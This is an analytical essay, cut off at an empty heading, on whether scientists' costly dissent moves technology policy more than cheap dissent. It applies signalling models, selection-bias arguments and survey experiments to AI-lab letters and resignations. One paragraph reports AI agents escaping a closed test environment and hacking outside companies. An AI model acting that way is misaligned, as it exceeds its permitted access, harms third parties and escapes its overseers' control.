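# Do costly signals from scientists move technology policy more than cheap ones?

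## Cheap and costly dissent, and what it means to move policy

Scientists and engineers have warned the public about technologies they helped to build since at least the first atomic bombs. Many signed a letter or a petition. A smaller number resigned, gave up money, refused certain work, or testified when testimony could end a career. A warning may carry more weight when the person giving it has risked or given up something, since few people give up a job for a belief they do not hold. The histories of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) offer evidence on whether governments and companies have changed their rules more after warnings that involved such risk or sacrifice than after those that did not.

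In 2026 the AI industry produced a cheap act of dissent and a costly one within six weeks. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) lists among the signers the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such tools. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic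 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, or become Coxon's to keep (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Did the resignation change AI governance more than the letter did, and if so, was that because of what Coxon gave up?

A signal is an act from which an audience infers what the sender privately knows or believes. Outsiders cannot see how dangerous a laboratory's researchers think their work is, but they can see what those researchers sign and whether they leave. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the sender, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that requires enough sacrifice that a sender who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to perform it. This definition compares a sincere sender with an insincere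 one, so a large sacrifice is not enough by itself. Someone who was about to leave for a better job anyway reveals very little by resigning "in protest".

Cheap talk can still be informative. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the July letter was striking because staff of bitter rivals had agreed on something. That agreement is a reason to take the letter seriously, regardless of what any signer gave up by signing.

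### What dissent costs

Eight forms of dissent recur in the history of dangerous technologies. Their usual costs to someone employed in the field are roughly as follows, where "access" means both seeing inside information and being heard by decision-makers.

| Form | Money | Career | Access | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to an authority | None | Slight where the employer tolerates it | Little change | Slight |
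| Open letter | None | Slight in a crowd, more for a junior or early signer | Relations with managers may cool | Breach of confidentiality, if the letter draws on inside knowledge |
| Testimony to a legislature or regulator | Lawyers' fees | Serious for a current employee | New hearing from officials, less trust at work | Perjury if false; confidentiality terms |
| Public pledge to refuse work | Grants or contracts forgone | Closes off some employers | Loss of restricted information | Usually none |
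| Moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) on one's own research | Little at first | A rival may publish first | None lost | None |
| Resignation | Salary and unvested shares | Depends on other offers | Inside view ends | Exit terms still apply |
| Forfeited equity | Can exceed years of salary | Little beyond the departure itself | None lost | Disputes over the exit agreement |
| Unauthorised disclosure | Lost job, legal defence | Can close the whole field | Ends once the employer finds the source | Lawsuit, or prosecution over state secrets |

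These are only tendencies, and the exceptions are large. In June 2025 about 270 current and former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), writing as private citizens, signed an open letter declaring their dissent from the agency's policies. Within days the agency put roughly 140 of them on leave. In September it suspended about 100 for two weeks without pay, and by their union's count it had by then fired nine probationary employees and sent six others notices of removal (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent*, 2025). Seven of those who lost their jobs have sued, arguing that the agency picked them because they had fewer civil-service protections, and not for any wrongdoing (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026). If they are right, the terms of employment determined whether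 a signer lost two weeks' pay or a job.

Some people who resign give up little. Mills notes that earlier researchers who left AI companies over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably left after their stock vested. Outsiders seldom know a leaver's finances, so this is uncertain. But a person with vested shares and other job offers loses little by resigning, apart from the work and the colleagues. Even Coxon's case is mixed. Coxon had been in the job for only four months and still held shares in OpenAI. But Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so an unvested grant may have been worth a lot.

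The consequences of disclosure vary at least as much. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Its *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* collects such cases. Of the six whistleblowers it names, one still works for the company in question. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, and remains unemployed. AIWI also describes sixteen cases in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. Anonymity protects insiders only while it lasts, and in one of those cases OpenAI's security team had set up a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages for the likely source of leaks.

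Expected cost differs from realised cost, which is what the sender actually loses. Expected cost is what the sender thought they might lose by acting, weighted by how likely the loss seemed. If an employee sees a one-in-ten chance that signing will lead to dismissal, and would lose $300,000 if dismissed, the expected cost is $30,000, whether the employer later does nothing or fires everyone on the list. Only the expected cost is evidence of the sender's belief, because the sender couldn't know the realised cost when deciding whether to sign. Newspapers report the realised cost, which indicates how the employer behaved.

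The penalty people expect for dissent can be smaller or larger than the one they receive. Emails that came out later showed that the EPA's ethics staff had found no fault with the signing, so a signer could reasonably have expected no punishment, and the firings do not make such a signature a sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, left OpenAI and declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. By AIWI's account, this put about $2 million of vested shares at risk, 85 percent of the family's net worth, so the expected cost was very high whether or not he lost the shares. Legal risk is often also a threat that may never materialise. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google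 DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

### Levels of policy effect

"Moving policy" can mean anything from a week of headlines to a treaty. Sociologists who study advocacy groups have had to break the idea up. Andrews and Edwards (2004), in *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, distinguish influence on the agenda, on access to decision-makers, on the policies adopted, on how officials carry them out, and on the long-term priorities of institutions. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, divide lawmaking into agenda setting, the content of a bill, its passage and its implementation. Warnings from scientists call for a slightly different scale, because so many of them end in a promise that never becomes law. Five levels cover most of the ground, and the examples show what each looks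 like, whatever brought it about:

1. Attention: Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days.
2. A place on the official agenda: the US Senate opened an investigation after insiders exposed Meta's rules on how its chatbots could talk to minors.
3. A stated commitment: OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the highest risk tier in its safety policy.
4. A binding rule: California's SB-53 was the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers.
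5. A rule that lasted: the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is still in force.

The gap between the first level and the fourth is wide, so a count of views or front pages is weak evidence about rules. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has most influence at the agenda-setting stage, and that conditions that help a movement gather support often hinder it once the attention-getting phase is over. The fifth level is needed because rules can be rescinded. For example, the EPA dissenters objected to the agency's move to rescind binding limits on certain long-lived chemicals in drinking water.

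The content of the rule also matters. Amenta and colleagues point out that dissenters can fail to get what they asked for and still win something substantial. Dissenters can also provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off than if they had stayed silent. A fair record should include both kinds of outcome.

Company policy differs from government policy. Companies can act fast. AIWI credits the engineer Jack Poulson's resignation and public campaign with helping to end Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. It also reports that Microsoft changed some safety features of an image generator after Shane Jones complained publicly, though it never withdrew the product. But a company's decision binds only that company, and the managers who made it can usually reverse it. An internal rule is therefore best classed as a stated commitment unless somebody outside the company can enforce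 it. The distinction matters in AI because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, which is the reason experts gave Nolan for the July signers' appeal to Washington.

### Four questions for every case

Cases as different as a physicists' petition and a software engineer's resignation become comparable if the same four questions go to each.

- What did the scientists do? This covers the form of the act, its date, its audience and the request.
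- What did they expect to lose, and what did they lose?
- What changed, and when? The answer needs a level from one to five, and it needs to say whether a company or a government made the change.
- What else could explain the change?

Sources can disagree about dates even for recent events. Nolan puts Coxon's post on a Monday, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) on the Tuesday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, on the Wednesday. A day or two matters little for a law that takes a year, but it matters more when politicians respond within 48 hours.

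The fourth question matters most, because a change that follows a warning may have had another cause. For example, on 21 July, a week before the July letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI paused some training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause. Nolan, writing in September, described pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to the growing concern that had led to the letter. Both accounts could be true, but the breach alarmed employees and managers alike, and a shared cause like that would produce a letter and a pause close together even if no manager had read the letter.

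Coxon's resignation raises the same difficulty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations over AI safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The warnings were much alike, but Lichtenberg argues that the audience had changed by September, since public opinion had turned against data centres. Senior Anthropic staff had also publicly endorsed Coxon's claims. Some of the reach may have come from a cascade, in which people take up a belief because they see others holding it. Hiscott and Hendrycks add that calls for a slowdown from AI companies' chief executives increased the attention.

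The forfeited shares are unlikely to explain the early surge. Mills reported them as a scoop when the post had already passed 115 million views, so most of those readers had probably not heard about them. The resignation was visible from the start and may have helped.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the dissenters who won. Studying only those is selection on the outcome, a problem that careful work on a single case can't fix. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how misleading such selection can be. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and noticed that all of them repressed or co-opted organised labour. Many concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head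 from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia alone, repression statistically accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the larger set, which included many stagnant countries that had also repressed labour, the figure was 7 percent and the slope was slightly negative.

Geddes says that so simple a test cannot disprove the theory, but it does show that the original evidence gave the theory little support. Nobody had chosen the East Asian countries for their growth, but the region grew unusually fast, so choosing by region had nearly the same effect. Picking cases of dissent by fame carries a similar risk, because famous dissent is more likely to have achieved something.

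Suppose that scientists wrote 1,000 open letters about a technology and 50 people resigned over it, and that ten of the letters and ten of the resignations each led to a binding rule. A resignation then had a one-in-five chance of success and a letter one in a hundred. A historian who studied only the twenty successes would find ten of each and might well conclude that resigning works no better than writing a letter. Missing failures can also make resignation look more effective than it is, because a failed letter still leaves a document with names on it, whereas a person who resigns to no effect may leave no public trace.

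Collections of real cases have this problem. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, and it found some change at the company in all six of the named ones. This is useful to an insider who wants to know what can happen, but it doesn't show how likely it is. AIWI is also inconsistent about causes, saying in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB-53 and in another that the direct link between the case and any policy is unknown. Academic research on movements has a similar problem. Amenta and colleagues found that it consists mainly of case studies of the largest movements, which typically conclude that the movement mattered, and that scholars still disagree widely about whether movements in general do.

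The record should therefore include failures as well as successes, and the most useful comparisons are between a cheap act and a costly one over the same technology in the same years. Decision-makers' papers, where they survive, are more helpful than the order of events, because minutes or a diary may show whether the scientists' protest came up when officials made their decision.

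## Why a cost can make a warning believable, and where that reasoning stops

By thinking about hiring, economists worked out how a sacrifice can make a claim believable. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Education in this model teaches nothing the employer values, but it can still separate good applicants from poor ones if the good ones can acquire it with less effort or expense.

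Spence's numerical example has two groups of applicants, with each member of the first worth 1 to the employer and each member of the second worth 2. An amount y of education costs someone in the first group y and someone in the second y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Education short of y* or beyond it adds cost without raising pay, so each applicant chooses either none or exactly y*. Someone in the first group nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so chooses none if y* is more than 1. Someone in the second group nets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so chooses y* if y* is less than 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, both groups behave as the employer expected, and the employer's later experience of the people hired confirms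 the belief.

For dissent, the equivalent of the rise in pay from 1 to 2 is whatever a scientist gains by being believed. Dissent proves sincerity only if it costs an insincere scientist more than they would gain by it, and costs a sincere scientist less than they would gain. These costs can differ even when two people resign from the same job and lose the same salary, because Spence counts psychic costs too. Someone who thinks the work could kill people gives up less by leaving, because they find it hard to do the job with a clear conscience, than someone who thinks the work is safe and likes the job. The sincere scientist may also gain more, because they want the restriction for its own sake.

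What a scientist gains by resigning matters as much as what they lose. If resigning forfeits $1 million of shares but the publicity brings $200,000 in speaking fees, an insincere scientist would lose $800,000 overall and would stay. If the publicity instead helped the same scientist raise money for a rival company, and that was worth $3 million to them, they would resign whatever they believed, and the audience could infer nothing about their sincerity from the forfeited shares. News reports of forfeited shares usually mention only the loss.

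Hiring differs from dissent in two ways that weaken the analogy. Spence's employer hires repeatedly and learns how productive people are, so mistaken beliefs about education don't last. Governments rarely find out whether a scientist who resigned was sincere, and they may wait decades to learn whether the scientist was right. Spence's applicants also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so they rely on a costly signal instead. A scientist who has advised ministers for thirty years already has a reputation and may not need to give up anything to be believed.

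Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody can signal, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With signalling, the first group earns 1 and the second nets 2 − y*/2, which is below 1.5 because y* exceeds 1. Something similar could happen in a profession if officials believed its warnings only after someone resigned. Its most worried members would keep leaving the laboratories where they could do some good.

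### When cheap talk informs

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a well-informed sender who makes a costless statement to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender ends up reporting only a range within which the truth lies. They also show that, under further assumptions, such statements are more informative when the two sides have more similar goals.

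Suppose, for example, that the danger of a technology lies somewhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants restrictions that match the danger, the scientist wants them 0.1 stricter, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the government took exact reports at face value, the scientist would add 0.1 to each, and the government would learn to discount them. But the scientist can still credibly send two coarse messages, "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The government responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A scientist who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so misreporting brings no gain. No finer set of messages is stable at this degree of disagreement. If the two sides differed by only 0.01, the scientist could credibly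 report as many as seven grades of danger, and if they differed by 0.25 or more, none.

"High" is the less precise of the two messages in this example, because from this scientist it could mean anything from 0.3 upwards. If the scientist instead wanted restrictions 0.1 looser than the government did, the boundary would move to 0.7, and "high" would mean at least 0.7. So a free warning is more informative when it comes from someone whose interests run against it. This applies to AI researchers who hold shares in their employer and ask for rules that would make those shares less valuable. A rule that also held back their employer's rivals might not lower the shares' value, so requests for such rules are harder to interpret.

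Public warnings also reach audiences the scientist may not have had in mind. *The Strategic Manipulation of Asymmetric Climate Conflicts* (Park, 2016) models a climate scientist whose bias everyone knows and who sends costless messages heard by two governments. If each government would rather act on the climate only when the other does not, an alarming message can push the scientist's own government to act, and the other government then does less. The scientist's country ends up worse off than if the scientist had kept quiet. In this model, the message reveals the home government's leanings but nothing about the climate itself. A warning issued during an arms race could conceivably have a similar effect.

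### Four kinds of cost

Governments that threaten war face the same problem as scientists who give warnings, because a state that would back down can make the same threat as one that would fight. Fearon (1997) distinguished two solutions in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can sink costs, for example by spending money they can't get back on mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish them, but only if they fail to carry it out.

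Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types of cost differ both in when senders incur them and in whether they depend on what the sender does next. Senders incur sunk costs immediately, whatever they do next, and tied-hands costs later, only if they go back on their word. That leaves two other combinations. Senders incur instalment costs later whatever they do, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. They incur reducible costs immediately but recover some of them by following through. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters makes a war less costly for itself, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Quek also gives the example of a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

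| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example among scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | Forfeiting unvested shares by resigning |
| Instalment | Over time | None | Years of lower pay outside the industry |
| Reducible | At once | Following through recovers some of it | Retraining for other work before threatening to leave |
| Tied hands | Later, if at all | Breaking the promise triggers it | Pledging in public never to take weapons money |

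Real acts usually combine several of these costs. A scientist who resigns publicly loses unvested shares, commits to a period of lower pay, and would find it embarrassing to return to the same employer. Quek notes that some instalments depend on the sender's willingness to keep paying them. A scientist who takes a pay cut to work for a charity can go back to industry two years later, so an audience learns more about this kind of sacrifice by waiting than by judging it on the day. In models with only a sunk cost or only a tied-hands cost, nobody bluffs in equilibrium, but Slantchev (2005) found in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that bluffing becomes possible when one act, such as mobilisation, combines both.

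Fearon and Quek wrote about threats and promises, which concern what the sender will do. A warning concerns the state of the world, and that changes which costs are useful. Sunk and instalment costs are evidence of what a scientist believes. A pledge to refuse work is mainly evidence of what the scientist will do, and only indirectly of how dangerous they think the work is. A contingent cost suits a warning best when it depends on whether the statement is false, as in sworn testimony, where a witness can be prosecuted for lying. But perjury covers only what a witness knows to be untrue, so a court could hardly convict anyone over a sincere forecast. An oath therefore adds more credibility to "the test failed in March" than to "this technology could kill millions".

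CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four types to AI. It classes a public commitment to test models as tying hands, spending on testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. It also warns that signals can be costly by accident, which fairly describes what happened to the EPA staff who signed the 2025 letter.

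Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, show how this reasoning can fail. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work well, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one and would willingly spend as much. This reverses Spence's condition. A company that expects to profit from lax rules could likewise outspend a cautious one on visible safety work, if the spending helped it avoid regulation. Patell and Guest add that intentions change when new people take over or when the same people change their minds. A resignation is good evidence of what someone believed when they left, but a company's promise also has to survive later changes in management and incentives.

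### Sincerity and accuracy

Even a signal that perfectly reveals what a scientist believes doesn't show that the belief is right. A made-up but not absurd example illustrates how much this matters. An official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. Each scientist in the field has a 60 percent chance of being alarmed if it is dangerous and a 30 percent chance if it is safe, since some scientists worry about safe things and others overlook dangerous ones. An alarmed scientist has a 60 percent chance of signing an open letter, compared with 30 percent for one who isn't alarmed but signs anyway, perhaps because a friend asked. An alarmed scientist has a 10 percent chance of resigning, compared with 1 percent for one who isn't alarmed.

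The scientist signs with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 if the danger is real, and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39 if it is not. A signature is therefore 1.23 times as likely when the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the official should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 1.23, which gives a 23.5 percent probability of danger. The same steps for a resignation give probabilities of 0.064 and 0.037, a ratio of 1.73.

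| What the official learns | Chance that the scientist is alarmed | Chance that the technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 36% | 20% |
| The scientist signed | 53% | 23.5% |
| The scientist resigned | 85% | 30.2% |
| The scientist is certainly alarmed | 100% | 33.3% |

The resignation is much better evidence than the signature that the scientist believes the warning, and it leaves the official close to certain of that. But a sincere scientist can still be wrong. However much one scientist gives up, the warning cannot raise the official's estimate of the chance of danger above 33.3 percent, because scientists are only twice as likely to be alarmed when the danger is real as when it is not.

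A warning can raise the probability of danger further when it comes from a scientist with better judgment. If a different scientist were alarmed 60 percent of the time when the danger was real and only 6 percent of the time when it was not, an official who was certain of their alarm would raise the probability to 71 percent. An official who already trusts this scientist to speak honestly should be moved more by their private remark than by any sacrifice from the first scientist. This is one reason to ask about a dissenter's expertise, and about what they had seen, before asking what they gave up.

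### Many scientists at once

An official can also count the scientists who don't resign. In the example, a scientist stays in the job with probability 93.6 percent if the danger is real and 96.3 percent if it is not, so each one who stays is slight evidence of safety. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.972, and multiplying the 1.73 for one resignation by 0.972 nineteen times gives about 1. If everyone decides independently, nineteen colleagues who stay cancel out one who leaves. By this arithmetic, a single resignation from a laboratory of several hundred people should make the official think the danger is less likely.

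People in one laboratory rarely decide independently whether to leave. They may all be waiting for the same shares to vest, and they have often seen the same test results. They also talk to one another, so one person may leave because a friend did, or stay because a friend has already made the point. If all nineteen stayed for a single shared reason, their choices count as one, and the probability of danger falls only from 30.2 to 29.6 percent. Similarly, five researchers who leave together to found a company are much weaker evidence of danger than five who leave separately without having talked.

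When scientists do decide independently, a letter is better evidence than resignations. In a laboratory of 100 scientists who behave as in the example, about 48 will sign if the danger is real and about 39 if it is not. An official who sees 48 signatures should put the chance of danger at 57 percent, and one who sees 39 should put it below 5 percent. Between six and seven scientists will resign if the danger is real and about four if it is not, and an official who counts six resignations should put the chance of danger at only 32 percent. One resignation is stronger evidence than one signature, but a letter gives every scientist a reason to reveal something, whereas nearly all of them will stay in their jobs whatever they think.

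The official has to know how many people could have signed, because a list of 48 names is much harder to interpret with no idea of who declined. The official also has to allow for people who would sign anything. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) builds a theory of protest around this problem. Some extremists protest regardless of what they privately know, to sway the leader. Others with strong views stay at home, hoping the leader will decide in ignorance. Moderates who are nearly indifferent don't bother. Only the moderates who care enough to act, and who act because of what they know, provide information. The leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold. If 1,000 scientists sign a letter and officials expected 800 of them to sign any such letter, it is as informative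 as a letter from the other 200. In a companion paper, *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, the audience is the electorate, which counts the people it sees acting and decides whether to replace the incumbent.

A small cost can make a petition more informative. In the model in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019), each citizen has a private hint about the facts and a personal cost of taking part, which is negative for those who enjoy it. People with very low costs always take part and people with very high costs never do, so turnout reveals only the hints of those in between. A protest's informativeness is the difference in expected turnout between the two states of the world, divided by the standard deviation of the number of activists who would come regardless. For the imaginary laboratory, the difference is nine signatures per hundred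 staff. If the number of people who would sign regardless also varied by about nine, officials would often mistake a safe technology for a dangerous one.

Ekmekci and Lauermann find that when joining a protest costs almost nothing, turnout is as informative as it can be if citizens have good private information or want much the same as the policy maker. Those with worrying information take part and the others stay away, so adding a cost would only do harm. But if citizens' information is weak and they would act on less evidence than the policy maker requires, nearly everyone takes part and turnout is uninformative. A moderate cost then keeps some of the unworried people away and makes turnout informative again. The model also implies that scientists may struggle to warn a sceptical government. If officials need a great deal of evidence to change course, each person expects that taking part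 won't tip the decision, and informative protest can collapse.

Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, shows that if each citizen's own information is too imprecise, no crowd is large enough to inform the policy maker. Ginzburg (2019), in *Slacktivism*, reaches a related result for official petitions that are easy to sign. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini predicted that protests would be more informative if people first shared information within their social groups, and their laboratory and online experiments supported this. So conversations between colleagues may make each signature on a letter better informed, even though they also make the signatures less independent. A letter from people who have worked on a system and compared their results should count for more than one with more signatures from scientists in neighbouring fields, even if neither group gave up anything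 to sign.

### Other ways that dissent can work

A resignation may change policy without persuading anyone that the scientist is sincere, for example through leverage. Managers have a reason to make concessions to an engineer who is hard to replace, even if they think the engineer's fears are nonsense. The more easily an engineer can find other work, the stronger the threat to leave, but the weaker a resignation is as evidence of belief, because the engineer gives up less. If employers in the case histories gave way mostly to people who could easily leave, leverage is the better explanation.

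Dissenters sometimes also bring new information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into two families. In one, which includes Crawford and Sobel's, senders can say whatever they like. In the other, the information is verifiable, and senders can withhold it but cannot lie about it. A leaked test report fits the second family. Once someone has authenticated it, it is equally strong evidence whether its source stayed anonymous and lost nothing or went to prison. A whistleblower's sacrifice may still matter before then, when journalists are deciding whether to spend a month checking the report.

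That decision to check is central to the theory of public attention in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993). A message that tells a politician only that the sender cares a great deal can be worth sending, because it may lead the politician to look into the matter. Rasmusen's lobbyist wants a policy whatever the facts, and acting costs the lobbyist the same whether the claim is true or false, so the cost alone doesn't distinguish honest lobbyists from bluffers. The chance that the politician will check limits bluffing. In the equilibrium that Rasmusen studies, the politician checks with a probability of one minus the ratio of the lobbyist's cost to the lobbyist's gain from winning.

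As a result, the more an act costs the lobbyist, the less often the politician checks the claim and the more often a false claim succeeds. Rasmusen's claims are about what voters want, but the same arithmetic applies to a claim of danger. Suppose a politician thinks the claim is 20 percent likely to be true, and checking it costs a fifth as much as wrongly ignoring it. If acting costs the lobbyist a tenth of the possible gain, the politician checks nine times in ten, and a false claim succeeds in 0.5 percent of all cases. If acting costs half of the gain, the politician checks half the time, and a false claim succeeds in 2.5 percent of cases. A large sacrifice could therefore do harm if officials treated it as a substitute for checking the evidence.

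A warning that gets attention also needs a clear request. *Loud and Clear* (2017) argues that protests with a focused message are more likely to influence Congress than those without one. Letters have an advantage because they can state a request. A resignation needs a separate statement to do that, and reporters may be more interested in the person than in the request.

Advisers who see a minister every week can explain a danger, answer objections and suggest a rule that officials could enforce. They usually want much of what the minister wants, and Crawford and Sobel found that cheap talk is most informative when speaker and listener have similar goals. Resigning generally ends this regular access. If private advice turns out to have moved policy in many of the cases, some costly acts probably reduced the influence of the people who performed them.

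### Leaving and objecting from within

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice as one between exit (leaving) and voice (staying to object). Hirschman (1994), an extract from the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, describes how voice can be "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells two of the book's examples. Businesses with cargo to ship, the customers with most reason to complain, switched from a state-owned railway to trucks, and the railway's managers did not much mind the lost revenue because the state subsidised the railway. Similarly, parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the public schools then lose the people who would have pressed for improvement.

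Like the subsidised railway, a laboratory with plenty of money and many applicants can withstand departures. It can replace a worried researcher within weeks, perhaps with someone less worried, and the next risky decision will meet fewer objections. If the most alarmed people have left, a later staff petition will also attract fewer signatures, and an official who doesn't know why may take this as good news.

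Exit and voice are not always separate. Hirschman observed that the hippies of the 1960s withdrew from society so spectacularly that their exit came close to being voice. The same is true of a resignation with a public statement, so more may be lost when someone leaves quietly. In a later article, Hirschman reconsidered treating voice simply as a cost, because the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 had shown that people can badly want to speak out. This complicates signalling theory, because an observer who counts a protester's lost time and wages but misses the satisfaction will overestimate both the sacrifice and what it proves.

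The usual reply to Hirschman's worry is that voice works because members could leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as costly for members and lets the leadership prevent it by changing policy. Voice is costly too, but it earns members a share of what the two sides save when nobody leaves. Suppose a safety team's departure would cost a company $10 million and the team $2 million, and the policy the team wants would cost the company $4 million. The company is $6 million better off giving way, provided it believes the team would otherwise leave. If it thinks the team won't accept the $2 million loss, it has no reason to change its policy.

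Leverage therefore depends on whether the threat to resign is credible, and an unexpected resignation uses up that threat without any bargaining. It can still strengthen the position of those who remain if managers conclude that others might follow. A team that says in advance what would make it leave, and has visibly arranged other work, has incurred one of Quek's reducible costs, and its members are still present when the managers decide.

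## Experiments on how audiences judge speakers who pay a price

Signalling theory assumes that audiences work out who would find a sacrifice worthwhile. Newspaper readers and politicians may not do this. They might be impressed by a sacrifice regardless of what it proves, or they might barely notice it. Experimenters can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same message with different facts about the speaker, so that any large difference in the groups' answers must come from those facts. The drawback is that participants usually spend only a few minutes considering a fictional speaker.

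### How large the price has to be

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test sunk, tied-hands, instalment and reducible costs. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one kind of cost at one of three levels, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

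| Kind of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds of cost, a low-cost threat was no more believable than a free one. Its average credibility was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. These results are consistent with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step.

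A high cost clearly helped when it was sunk (a rise of 0.85 points over a costless threat, p < 0.001) and helped somewhat less when it tied the sender's hands (0.46 points, p = 0.035). Costs paid in instalments produced a rise of 0.35 points, but this evidence is weak because a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven even if the cost had no effect. If people judge scientists the same way, years of lower pay outside industry may impress them less than an equal sum lost all at once by resigning.

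In the costless column, the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four versions, even though X has nothing at stake in any of them. People were randomly assigned to the versions, so most of that gap presumably comes from the wording, and comparing ratings along a row is safer than comparing them down a column. The gap is also larger than the effect of a high sunk cost, which suggests that the way a reporter describes a sacrifice could matter about as much as its size.

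Costless threats were fairly effective. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of people who read the costless version thought the threat credible. Quek had found similar results in earlier games played for real rewards, where 51 percent of online players and 56 percent of players at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology backed down when they received a costless threat. Senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost in those games, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. The cost was low, so a higher one might have changed receivers' behavior.

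Evidence is limited on whether officials judge signals more shrewdly than the public does, but Quek cites a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a highly elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. A bigger difficulty is that Quek's participants judged whether a country would keep its word, not whether a danger was real.

### Advocacy and setting an example

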